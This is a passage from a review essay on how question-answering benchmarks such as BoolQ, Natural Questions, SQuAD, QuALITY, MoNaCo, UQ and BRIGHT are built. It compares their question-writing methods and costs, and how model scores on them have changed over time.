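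Nangia and colleagues did not sort the questions by the reasoning they need. Trained writers asked more "why" questions and fewer that began with "who" or "when", which may mean their questions needed more inference. But 15% of the questions from the expert-feedback group were generic, such as "What is the main point of the passage?", compared with 3% in the baseline group. The expert-feedback group's answer options were also longer, averaging 9.1 words against 3.7. Nangia and colleagues suspect that much of the difficulty comes from subtle answer options. If so, the method may do little for yes/no questions like BoolQ's, because writers can't refine the options.

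Telling writers which kind of reasoning to aim for may work better. Writers for QuAIL, another multiple-choice dataset, had to produce nine specific types of question for each passage, and writers for Cosmos QA were encouraged to ask about causes and commonsense deductions. Using the answers of 90 models, Nangia and colleagues estimated that both datasets are harder than the questions from any of their own four groups. However, both datasets also draw on blogs and personal stories, so the instructions may not fully explain the difficulty.

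### Writing to beat a model

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, used SQuAD's method but added an opponent:

1. A worker reads a paragraph, writes a question and highlights the answer.
2. A model trained on SQuAD answers the question.
3. If the model's answer overlaps with the worker's by an F1 of more than 40%, the model wins and the worker tries again.
4. Three other people answer the evaluation questions, and the team drops any question on which none of them matches the writer's answer.

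Annotators wrote 12,000 questions against each of three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is the weakest and predates BERT. The longest phrase that a question shares with its passage averaged 3.0 words in SQuAD, 2.2 in the questions written against BiDAF and 2.0 in those written against RoBERTa.

The team also sorted 100 questions from each dataset, including Natural Questions, by what answering them requires. The passage gave the answer almost word for word for 57% of SQuAD's questions, 42% of the natural ones and 8% of those written against BiDAF. Search users asked fewer of these literal questions than ordinary annotators did, which supports the argument made for BoolQ. But annotators who had to beat a model, even a weak one, asked far fewer still.

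Not all of the remaining 92% need inference, because the "word for word" category also excludes questions that only paraphrase the passage. Still, Bartolo and colleagues found that questions written against a model more often required outside knowledge or combining several facts, and that stronger models led to more such questions. This is the best evidence that paid writers can write more questions that need inference when they have a reason to. The evidence doesn't cover yes/no questions, because the sample from Natural Questions includes only questions with a short answer taken from the text.

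One objection is that the questions depend on which model the annotators are trying to beat. About 11% of the questions written against BiDAF asked for a comparison, compared with 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa, probably because BiDAF was especially bad at comparisons. Some questions also exploit quirks of a single trained copy of a model. When the team retrained BERT from a different random starting point, the new copy correctly answered about 20% of the questions the first copy had gotten wrong. The questions also become less difficult as models improve. After training on all the new data, RoBERTa came within about five points of the human score on the questions written against BiDAF.

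The questions also became harder for people. Human answers matched the question writer's with an F1 of 78.5 on questions written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa. The share of questions the team dropped as unanswerable rose from 12% to 17%. Some of the added difficulty may therefore come from unclear questions.

### Does beating a model give better training data?

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a randomised study in which 741 crowdworkers wrote questions about the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia articles. One group tried to fool BERT, another ELECTRA, and a third wrote without a model. All the workers earned 75 cents for five questions, and those in the first two groups earned another 15 cents for each question that fooled the model.

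The passages came from Natural Questions, so the study's questions can also be compared with natural questions about similar text. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 after training on about 11,300 questions of each kind. The first column is an average over 12 question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions.

| Training questions | 12 datasets (average) | Natural Questions | Questions written against RoBERTa |
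|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 57.0 | 66.9 | 23.8 |
| Written without a model | 57.5 | 61.7 | 23.4 |
| Written to fool BERT, whether or not they did | 55.6 | 62.6 | 31.6 |
| Written to fool BERT, successful ones only | 51.0 | 56.6 | 32.2 |

Training on questions that had fooled a model improved performance on other questions of that kind and usually reduced it on the rest. The full set of questions written to fool the model made better training data than the successful ones alone, perhaps because the successful ones include more odd cases. The bonus also changed what people asked. Of the 1,130 development questions that fooled BERT, 50 began with "when", compared with 148 of those written without a model. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers stopped asking for them.

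Natural questions weren't better training data in these results either. RoBERTa did about equally well on average when trained on natural questions or ordinary written ones, and BERT did much better when trained on the written ones (46.3 against 30.4).

Bartolo and colleagues had more encouraging results with a weak opponent. RoBERTa scored 66.9 on Natural Questions after training on questions written against BiDAF, compared with 62.8 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions and 61.6 after training on questions written against RoBERTa. A weak opponent may rule out only the most literal questions, while a strong one leads writers to questions that few people would ask. Kaushik and colleagues used two strong opponents, which could partly explain their less encouraging results.

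### Slow reading and quick checks

Another approach makes a human in a hurry the opponent. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, hired 22 freelancers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. They read whole stories and articles averaging about 5,000 tokens and wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each. Two groups of people then answered every question:

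- Five people read the question first and then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, plus five seconds to choose an answer.
- Three or five others read the full text without a time limit and judged whether the question was clear.

If most of the hurried group got a question wrong and the careful readers agreed on a clear answer, the question counted as hard and its writer earned a bonus. About half of the final 6,737 questions met this standard.

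This largely removed the word-matching clue. Always picking the option that shares the most words with the text scores 26.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Other clues remained, because the best model of the time scored 43.3% without seeing the text. It scored 55.4% with excerpts, and people scored 93.5% with the full text.

The questions seem to need a lot of inference. In a sample of 500, about a third asked for the best description of something, 31% asked why something happened, and 28% asked for interpretation, as in "How do you think Meredith feels about the rest of the crew?" (A question could have more than one type.) But the researchers sorted the questions without reading the full texts, so they couldn't always tell whether a text stated the answer directly.

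The hard questions also don't differ much from the easy ones in the type of reasoning they need. About 30% of the hard questions involved interpretation, compared with 25% of the easy ones. Careful readers thought that 81% of the hard questions and 74% of the easy ones required at least a long paragraph or two of context. The timed check therefore seems to select mainly for questions whose answers are slow to find, and much of the inference probably comes from having skilled writers read a whole story before writing questions.

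### Curiosity on request

TyDi QA prompted writers with the opening words of an article, and two recent benchmarks use similar ideas to get questions that need much longer chains of reasoning. *MONACO* (Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) asked 24 crowdworkers to write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef. The workers saw five examples of time-consuming questions but had no template to fill in. One question was whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. It's a yes/no question, like those in BoolQ, but answering it takes 16 steps and evidence from 719 Wikipedia pages.

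MoNaCo's questions average five reasoning steps, compared with 2.2 for HotpotQA and 1.1 for Natural Questions. The builders split each question into steps whose answers can each be found on a single page, and 38% of the questions then require an operation such as adding up or averaging the results. This differs from the inference in BoolQ, where a reader must infer an answer from one paragraph, because the difficulty in MoNaCo is planning the search and combining many facts.

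To test whether MoNaCo's questions seem natural, Wolfson and colleagues had 18 graduate students judge 100 of them and 100 from each of eight other benchmarks. Without knowing each question's source, the students guessed whether an expert, an ordinary user or a computer script had written it, and rated how likely the asker was to know the answer already.

| Most likely writer | MoNaCo | Natural Questions |
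|---|---|---|
| An expert | 49% | 13% |
| An ordinary user | 31% | 80% |
| A script | 20% | 7% |

On both measures, MoNaCo came closer to the four benchmarks it classes as natural than to the four it classes as artificial. But the "natural" group includes DROP, whose questions paid annotators wrote, so the study measures whether a question sounds natural and can't show that anyone wanted the answer. Each question also got only one rating, so agreement between the students can't be measured.

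For *GISA*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to start from real curiosity. Fifteen graduate students browsed websites on topics such as politics and history and noted questions that occurred to them. In one example, a reader of political news sees that martial law has been declared in South Korea and wonders whether it has happened there before. The students then rewrote each question so that it had a definite answer that no single web page already provided. The martial law question became a request for a table of all South Korean presidents showing which of them declared it.

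Few people would ask for the table in that form, even if the curiosity is real. The rewriting also adds difficulty that has little to do with inference. The best system tested in early 2026 got 19% of the 373 answers completely right. About two-thirds of the queries ask for a table, and a table counts as wrong if a single entry is wrong. The same system got about 65% of the table entries right. In a sample of 50 failures, nearly a third of the errors came from not following instructions, such as using the wrong column headings.

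### The case for expert writers

Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, argue that a benchmark works like a trivia tournament, because both use questions to find out who is best at answering. A question helps only if good answerers get it right more often than weaker ones. In their simulation, telling two systems apart reliably takes about 2,500 questions if every question meets this condition, and about 15,000 if three-quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly labelled. BoolQ's test set has 3,245 questions, so almost all of them would have to meet the condition for it to separate two systems reliably.

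They think search queries fall short because nobody has edited them. Natural Questions includes a query about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics, with 1960 and 1980 as the accepted answers. Those answers are complete only if the query is about the men's ice hockey team, because the women's team won in 1998 and 2018. An experienced trivia writer would rule out the other readings. For example, one trivia question about the television doctor Gregory House includes a warning that he is not Sherlock Holmes, even though he lives at number 221B.

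Questions in Quizbowl, a competition for school and university teams, are several sentences long and run from obscure clues to well-known ones. A player can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Better players answer earlier, so one question can separate players at many levels. After the author finishes a question, an editor checks it for ambiguity and adjusts the clues.

Experts can also write questions that mislead systems relying on word matching. Given the clue "this author opens *Crime and Punishment*", one system confidently answered Dostoevsky. In the full question, the narrator of a story called *Cogwheels* opens the novel, and the correct answer is the author of *Cogwheels*.

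Boyd-Graber and Börschinger are just as critical of untrained crowdworkers. They looked at 100 SQuAD questions on which a new system had beaten an older one and judged about two-thirds of the wins to be spurious. In most of the spurious wins, the two systems' answers were essentially the same. Their argument therefore supports skilled question writing, but gives no reason to prefer SQuAD's method to BoolQ's.

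They don't measure whether expert questions separate systems better than search queries do or need more inference. Trivia questions mainly test knowledge, and a player who knows the fact may need no reasoning. *Quizbowl* (2019) notes that trivia writers try to make players combine several facts, but that questions that truly require this are hard to write. HotpotQA's builders had the same aim, but Pang and colleagues cite evidence that a single fact is enough to answer many of its questions.

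Questions written to fool a model also get harder for people, and pairing experts with a model could address this. *Evaluating Machine Intelligence with Question Answering* (Rodriguez, 2021) describes a system in which people and machines write trivia questions together. The resulting questions are hard to answer by matching patterns but no harder for people.

Whether questions should be natural depends partly on what a benchmark is for. Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, trace the field to two traditions, Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence and Cyril Cleverdon's comparison of library catalogue indexes. The first aims for more intelligent systems and the second for systems that serve their users. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger admit that trivia questions are "fake", since the asker knows the answer, and that trivia writers don't know what real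 users need. But they consider trivia questions no more fake than a final exam.

### Can a language model do the writing?

Language models could write questions far more cheaply, but the evidence from 2025 is discouraging. Gill and colleagues generated questions that were much easier than the human-written originals, and the models that Proebsting and Poliak tested left even stronger clues than crowdworkers had.

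The user study for MoNaCo adds little to this case because it is weak evidence of what a current language model would write. The four benchmarks that MoNaCo classes as partly machine-generated seemed the least natural, but this category covers questions that software assembled from smaller parts or from templates. It even includes HotpotQA, whose questions crowdworkers wrote.

Both 2025 studies gave models much the same task as the human writers. They didn't test whether a model would write questions that need more inference if it had to beat an opponent or revise its work after expert feedback, as writers did in the more successful human studies.

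### What do the methods cost?

| Method | Cost per question | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| No training (Nangia and colleagues) | $1.75 | Writing |
| Explanations (Nangia and colleagues) | $2.00 | Writing |
| Expert feedback (Nangia and colleagues) | $3.76, or $4.23 with the experts' time | Training and writing |
| Crowd feedback (Nangia and colleagues) | $5.00 | Training, grading and writing |
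| Beating a model (Bartolo and colleagues) | about $0.75 | Training, writing and checking |
| Beating a model (Kaushik and colleagues) | about $1 per successful question | Pilots, writing and checking a sample |
| Slow reading and timed checks (Pang and colleagues) | $9.10 | Writing and both checks, including rejected questions |
| Personas (Wolfson and colleagues) | $0.90, plus about $19 for the answer | Writing and answering |
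| Noting questions while reading (Zhu and colleagues) | over an hour of work | Everything from the first idea to the final check |

Training writers is mostly a one-off expense. Once Nangia and colleagues had trained them, each further question cost $1.75, the same as in the baseline group, so expert feedback would add much less to the cost per question in a larger dataset.

For comparison, the annotation time for each answered question in Natural Questions would cost about $0.68 at $15 an hour. Writing questions against a model costs about the same as having one person answer search queries. It is cheaper than the other methods and has the clearest evidence of added inference.

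The $19 figure for MoNaCo is an estimate from its pay rates. Workers received 20 cents for a single answer and 50 cents for a list, and the 1,315 questions required about 90,000 intermediate answers. Writing the questions was a small part of the cost. A search query that needed as many steps would cost as much to answer, so taking questions from real users would save less than a dollar per question at this level of difficulty.

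## How hard do natural questions remain as models improve?

A question can be hard without needing inference, because it is ambiguous, asks about something obscure or has a wrong official answer. A question that needs inference can be easy, like BoolQ's question about the sea snake. A model may also skip the inference if it learned the answer in training, such as that the San Jose Sharks have never won the Stanley Cup. A benchmark's scores, including the high scores on BoolQ, therefore don't show whether its questions need inference.

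### BoolQ scores since 2019

The best model in the original BoolQ study scored 80.4% in 2019. A year later, Bowman and colleagues reached 84.0% with XLNet and 85.4% with RoBERTa. *HEFT* lists scores for larger language models that had no BoolQ training and for Llama 2 7B, a small model that the paper's author trained on BoolQ. The figures below are for the development set unless marked otherwise.

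| Model | Year | Trained on BoolQ? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | – | – | 62.2% |
| BERT, trained on MultiNLI first | 2019 | Yes | 80.4% (test set) |
| XLNet | 2020 | Yes | 82.0% to 84.0% |
| RoBERTa (Bowman and colleagues) | 2020 | Yes | 83.0% to 85.4% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | No | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | No | 77.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | No | 85.0% |
| Five best systems on the SuperGLUE leaderboard | 2023 | Yes | 90.5% to 92.4% (test set) |
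| Llama 2 7B (*HEFT*) | 2025 | Yes | 85.2% to 85.5% |

Only about 90% of BoolQ's labels are correct, so the leaderboard systems of 2023 had little room to improve their scores. By then, BoolQ scores could no longer reliably rank the best models.

More recent scores come from smaller or specialised models and depend heavily on the test set-up. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) tested a language model specialised in longevity on 744 BoolQ questions, and it scored 66.9% in one set-up and 79.0% in another. In the first, it ran out of space before finishing about 17% of its responses, but it got about 80% of the readable answers right. The 12-point gap therefore has little to do with how well the model reads.

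*HEFT* still used BoolQ to test inferential reasoning in 2025. Its main result is that a new training method scored 85.17% after a short run, while a standard method scored 85.05% after a much longer one. The difference is four questions out of 3,270, well within sampling error. *HEFT* also credits its method with unlocking "high-level reasoning capabilities". Training raised Llama 2 7B's score by about eight points, but some of that gain could come from learning the answer format or the habits of BoolQ's annotators.

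*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) uses BoolQ to test how well a new model understands passages. It describes the passages as possibly lacking the answer, which is mistaken because BoolQ's builders left out the questions that annotators couldn't answer.

### Natural Questions and two written datasets

On the short-answer version of Natural Questions, the learned search system of Lee, Chang and Toutanova gave an exactly correct answer 33.3% of the time in 2019, and the FiD model reached 51.4% a year later. Two annotators' short answers to the same question match only 49.2% of the time, though FiD had an easier test because it could match any of several reference answers. Even with several reference answers, a system could answer most questions acceptably and still score far below 100%.

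Scores from different years are hard to compare because researchers now use the dataset for different tasks. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) gives models only the question, so they must answer from memory. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) supplies a Wikipedia passage as evidence. In *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026), a search system has to find the evidence in Wikipedia for both Natural Questions and BoolQ, although BoolQ originally supplied a single passage chosen by an annotator.

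For written questions, Vendrow and colleagues provide scores on their cleaned samples of SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. The models date from January 2025 or earlier:

| Model | SQuAD 2.0 (164 questions) | DROP (209 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| o1, high reasoning setting | 97.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 98.2% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4o (November) | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 78.7% | 98.6% |
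| Mistral Small | 87.2% | 88.0% |

o3-mini got nearly all of the DROP questions right but a fifth of the SQuAD 2.0 questions wrong, even though the SQuAD 2.0 questions generally need less reasoning. Vendrow and colleagues don't explain this result, but the model may have misjudged when to decline a question because the passage doesn't answer it.

DROP is still hard for small models. In *Think Twice* (2026), open base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, scored between 29.9 and 71.7 on it. Granite 4.1 8B scored 71.7 and Qwen3.5 9B scored 53.7, but after further training, Qwen averaged 61.9 on a broad set of other benchmarks and Granite averaged 46.7. A base model's DROP score may therefore reflect how readily it produces a short answer as much as how well it reasons.

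### Did natural datasets last longer?

In 2020, Clark, Choi and colleagues noted that SQuAD and the conversational dataset CoQA, whose question writers had seen the text, were "mostly solved", while Natural Questions and QuAC, whose question writers had not seen it, were "largely unsolved". They expected questions written without seeing the text to remain difficult for simple models for longer.

But SQuAD was four years old by then, and Natural Questions was only one. BoolQ is now old enough for a fairer comparison. The best systems had reached the highest score its labels allow by 2023, four years after its release, so there is no sign that it stayed difficult for longer than SQuAD. Natural Questions may have, but its scores stayed low partly because its questions have several acceptable answers.

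CoQA and QuAC are a better pair to compare because both are conversational datasets from 2018. The difference between them supports the view of Clark, Choi and colleagues, but crowdworkers wrote QuAC's questions on a set topic, so the difference is evidence for hiding the text from question writers.

### What a high score can hide

Wrong labels and badly written questions make it hard to interpret a model's remaining errors. Vendrow and colleagues tested two dozen models on 250 SQuAD 2.0 questions and on a cleaned version of the set. The models averaged 56.2 errors on the original set (about 78% accuracy) and 9.9 on the cleaned version (about 94%). Flaws in the benchmark caused 82% of the original errors on SQuAD 2.0 and 77% on DROP.

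But the noise also hid real failures. When a question asked which of two events happened second, three models nearly always chose the one that happened first, including on more than 85% of similar questions that the researchers generated. Vendrow and colleagues argue that developers miss such problems because they retire a benchmark once scores level off at around 90% to 95% and attribute the remaining errors to bad labels.

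Seeing a benchmark's questions and answers during training can raise a model's score without any improvement in reading. Natural Questions has no public test set, so *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* reports results on the validation set, whose answers have been public for years. The paper also notes that the passages in Natural Questions generally agree with what models learned in training. A correct answer therefore doesn't show whether the model relied on the passage or on what it had learned. Datasets with annotator-written questions about Wikipedia passages, such as SQuAD, have the same problem.

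### Harder questions from real people

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tension between difficulty and realism. Exam-style benchmarks can be very hard but differ from what people ask, while questions from users tend to be common and easy. *UQ* therefore collects questions that people asked online and nobody answered. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2024) instead uses questions whose supporting evidence is hard to recognise, and *WildSEEK* uses questions that people ask chatbots.

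| Benchmark | Where the questions come from | Who or what judges | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildSEEK | 3,077 queries to chatbots | An automatic fact-checker and a language model | Factuality of 0.87 to 0.89 without web search and 0.85 to 0.92 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1 (2026) |
| UQ | 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange | Language models, then volunteers with expertise | The best model's answers passed the first check on 15% of questions (2025) |
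| BRIGHT | 1,384 queries, 749 of them from Stack Exchange | Comparison with passages that a student and two experts approved | A leading search model scored 18.3 out of 100, against 59.0 on ordinary search benchmarks (2024) |

### Questions without a single right answer

*WildSEEK* separates factoid queries, which one source can settle, from analytical ones, which call for comparison, advice or judgment. A yes/no question can be either. "Can the lithium batteries used to power e cigarettes explode?" would fit in BoolQ, but BoolQ's annotators would reject a question about whether a courthouse wedding makes a later ceremony less special, because it asks for an opinion. Classifiers trained on the WildSEEK dataset label about 60% of information-seeking queries to chatbots as analytical.

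The fact-checker handles only factoid queries. It splits a response into claims, searches the web for evidence and checks each claim. GPT-5.4 mini does every step except the search. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite all did fairly well, and web search significantly improved factuality only for Gemini.

GPT-5.4 mini checks answers to analytical queries for faults such as flattery, a focus on the United States or advice without a suitable warning, but the answers aren't scored for correctness. Across all the criteria, it found faults in 10.4% of cases for analytical queries and 6.4% for factoid ones. The largest gap was in advice that lacked a disclaimer or a referral to a professional, at 21.3% for analytical queries and 7.3% for factoid ones. These faults concern how models treat users, so the higher rate doesn't show that analytical queries need more inference.

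Even people found the faults hard to judge. When two of the researchers labelled 222 responses, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.79 after discussion. GPT-5.4 mini's judgments had a precision of 87% and a recall of 75%, so it probably missed about a quarter of the faults. It also comes from the same developer as one of the models it judged.

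### Questions that nobody has answered

Nie and colleagues started with about 3 million unanswered questions from 80 Stack Exchange sites and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Rules kept questions that were at least two years old, had no answers and had attracted enough views and votes. This left 33,916.
2. GPT-4o tried to answer each one. Another model, o4-mini, then judged whether the question was clear, solvable and objective, and how likely GPT-4o and human experts were to get it right. This left 7,685.
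3. Human reviewers picked the final 500.

People asked these questions because they wanted the answers, but the benchmark keeps only one in 6,000. The second selection step also favors questions that are hard for a model. By o4-mini's estimate, the average chance that experts could solve a question fell from 77.8% before this step to 32.2% after it.

The questions are hard for different reasons. Many of the mathematics questions ask for a proof. Some of the science fiction questions describe part of a plot and ask for the book's title, which takes a lot of searching but may take little inference.

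The questions have no answer key, so Nie and colleagues use language models to screen the answers. The models look for factual and logical errors, check whether each answer fits the question, and repeat their judgments before voting. Human experts then review the answers that pass, and by August 2025 they had confirmed that some were correct. The 15% in the table is the share that passed the screening, so it may include wrong answers. Newer models may also do much better on these questions.

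### Evidence that is hard to recognise

BRIGHT tests whether a search system can find passages that would help someone answer a long question. For the Stack Exchange questions, annotators followed links from answers that the asker had accepted or that had more than five votes, and marked the helpful passages in the linked pages. They then searched Google for pages on the same topic that did not help, and added those as wrong choices.

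In BRIGHT, people choose the evidence for each question, whereas in Natural Questions and BoolQ, Google chose the page that might contain the answer. This should reduce the bias towards passages that repeat the question's words. However, BRIGHT treats every passage that the annotators didn't mark for a question as irrelevant, so a system can lose points for finding useful evidence that nobody linked to.

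The score, nDCG@10, depends on where the relevant passages appear among the first ten results:

nDCG@10 = [Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [the same sum for the best possible order]

Here i is a passage's position, and relᵢ is 1 if the passage is relevant and 0 if it isn't. If only one passage is relevant, a system scores 100 out of 100 for putting it first and 50 for putting it third.

BRIGHT's questions are also long and technical, so the drop from 59.0 to 18.3 doesn't prove that inference is the obstacle. In a second, more informative experiment, a language model reasoned about the question before the search, and scores rose by up to 12.2 points. Some of this gain may come from vocabulary, since the written reasoning can contain words that appear in the right passage but not in the question. *TongSearch-QR* (2025) passes a model's reasoning about the question to BM25, which only matches words.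 *QReason* (September 2026) still treated BRIGHT as a challenging test for systems that rank search results.

Only 54% of BRIGHT's queries come from Stack Exchange. The others are coding and mathematics problems, some of which GPT-4 reworded. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) extends only the Stack Exchange part, because the rest relies heavily on specialised syntax and formal logic.

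### When answering becomes the hard part

Clark, Lee and colleagues argued from the idea that answering a subtle question is easier than writing one. That makes sense for BoolQ, where an annotator needs only a Wikipedia article and careful reading. The idea holds less well for harder questions. BRIGHT needed two doctoral students in the relevant field to check each annotation, and for MoNaCo's questions, answering cost about 20 times as much as writing. UQ uses existing questions that no annotator can answer.

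BRIGHT reduces the annotators' work by using answers as well as questions from real people. Stack Exchange users had already done the difficult work of answering the questions and linking to sources, so the annotators only had to judge whether the linked passages helped. This only works for questions that someone has answered well.

For unanswered questions, Nie and colleagues rely on answers being easier to check than to produce. They found that as models improved, their ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to answer them. But measuring this required questions with known answers, so they took 500 from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark that experts wrote to be difficult.
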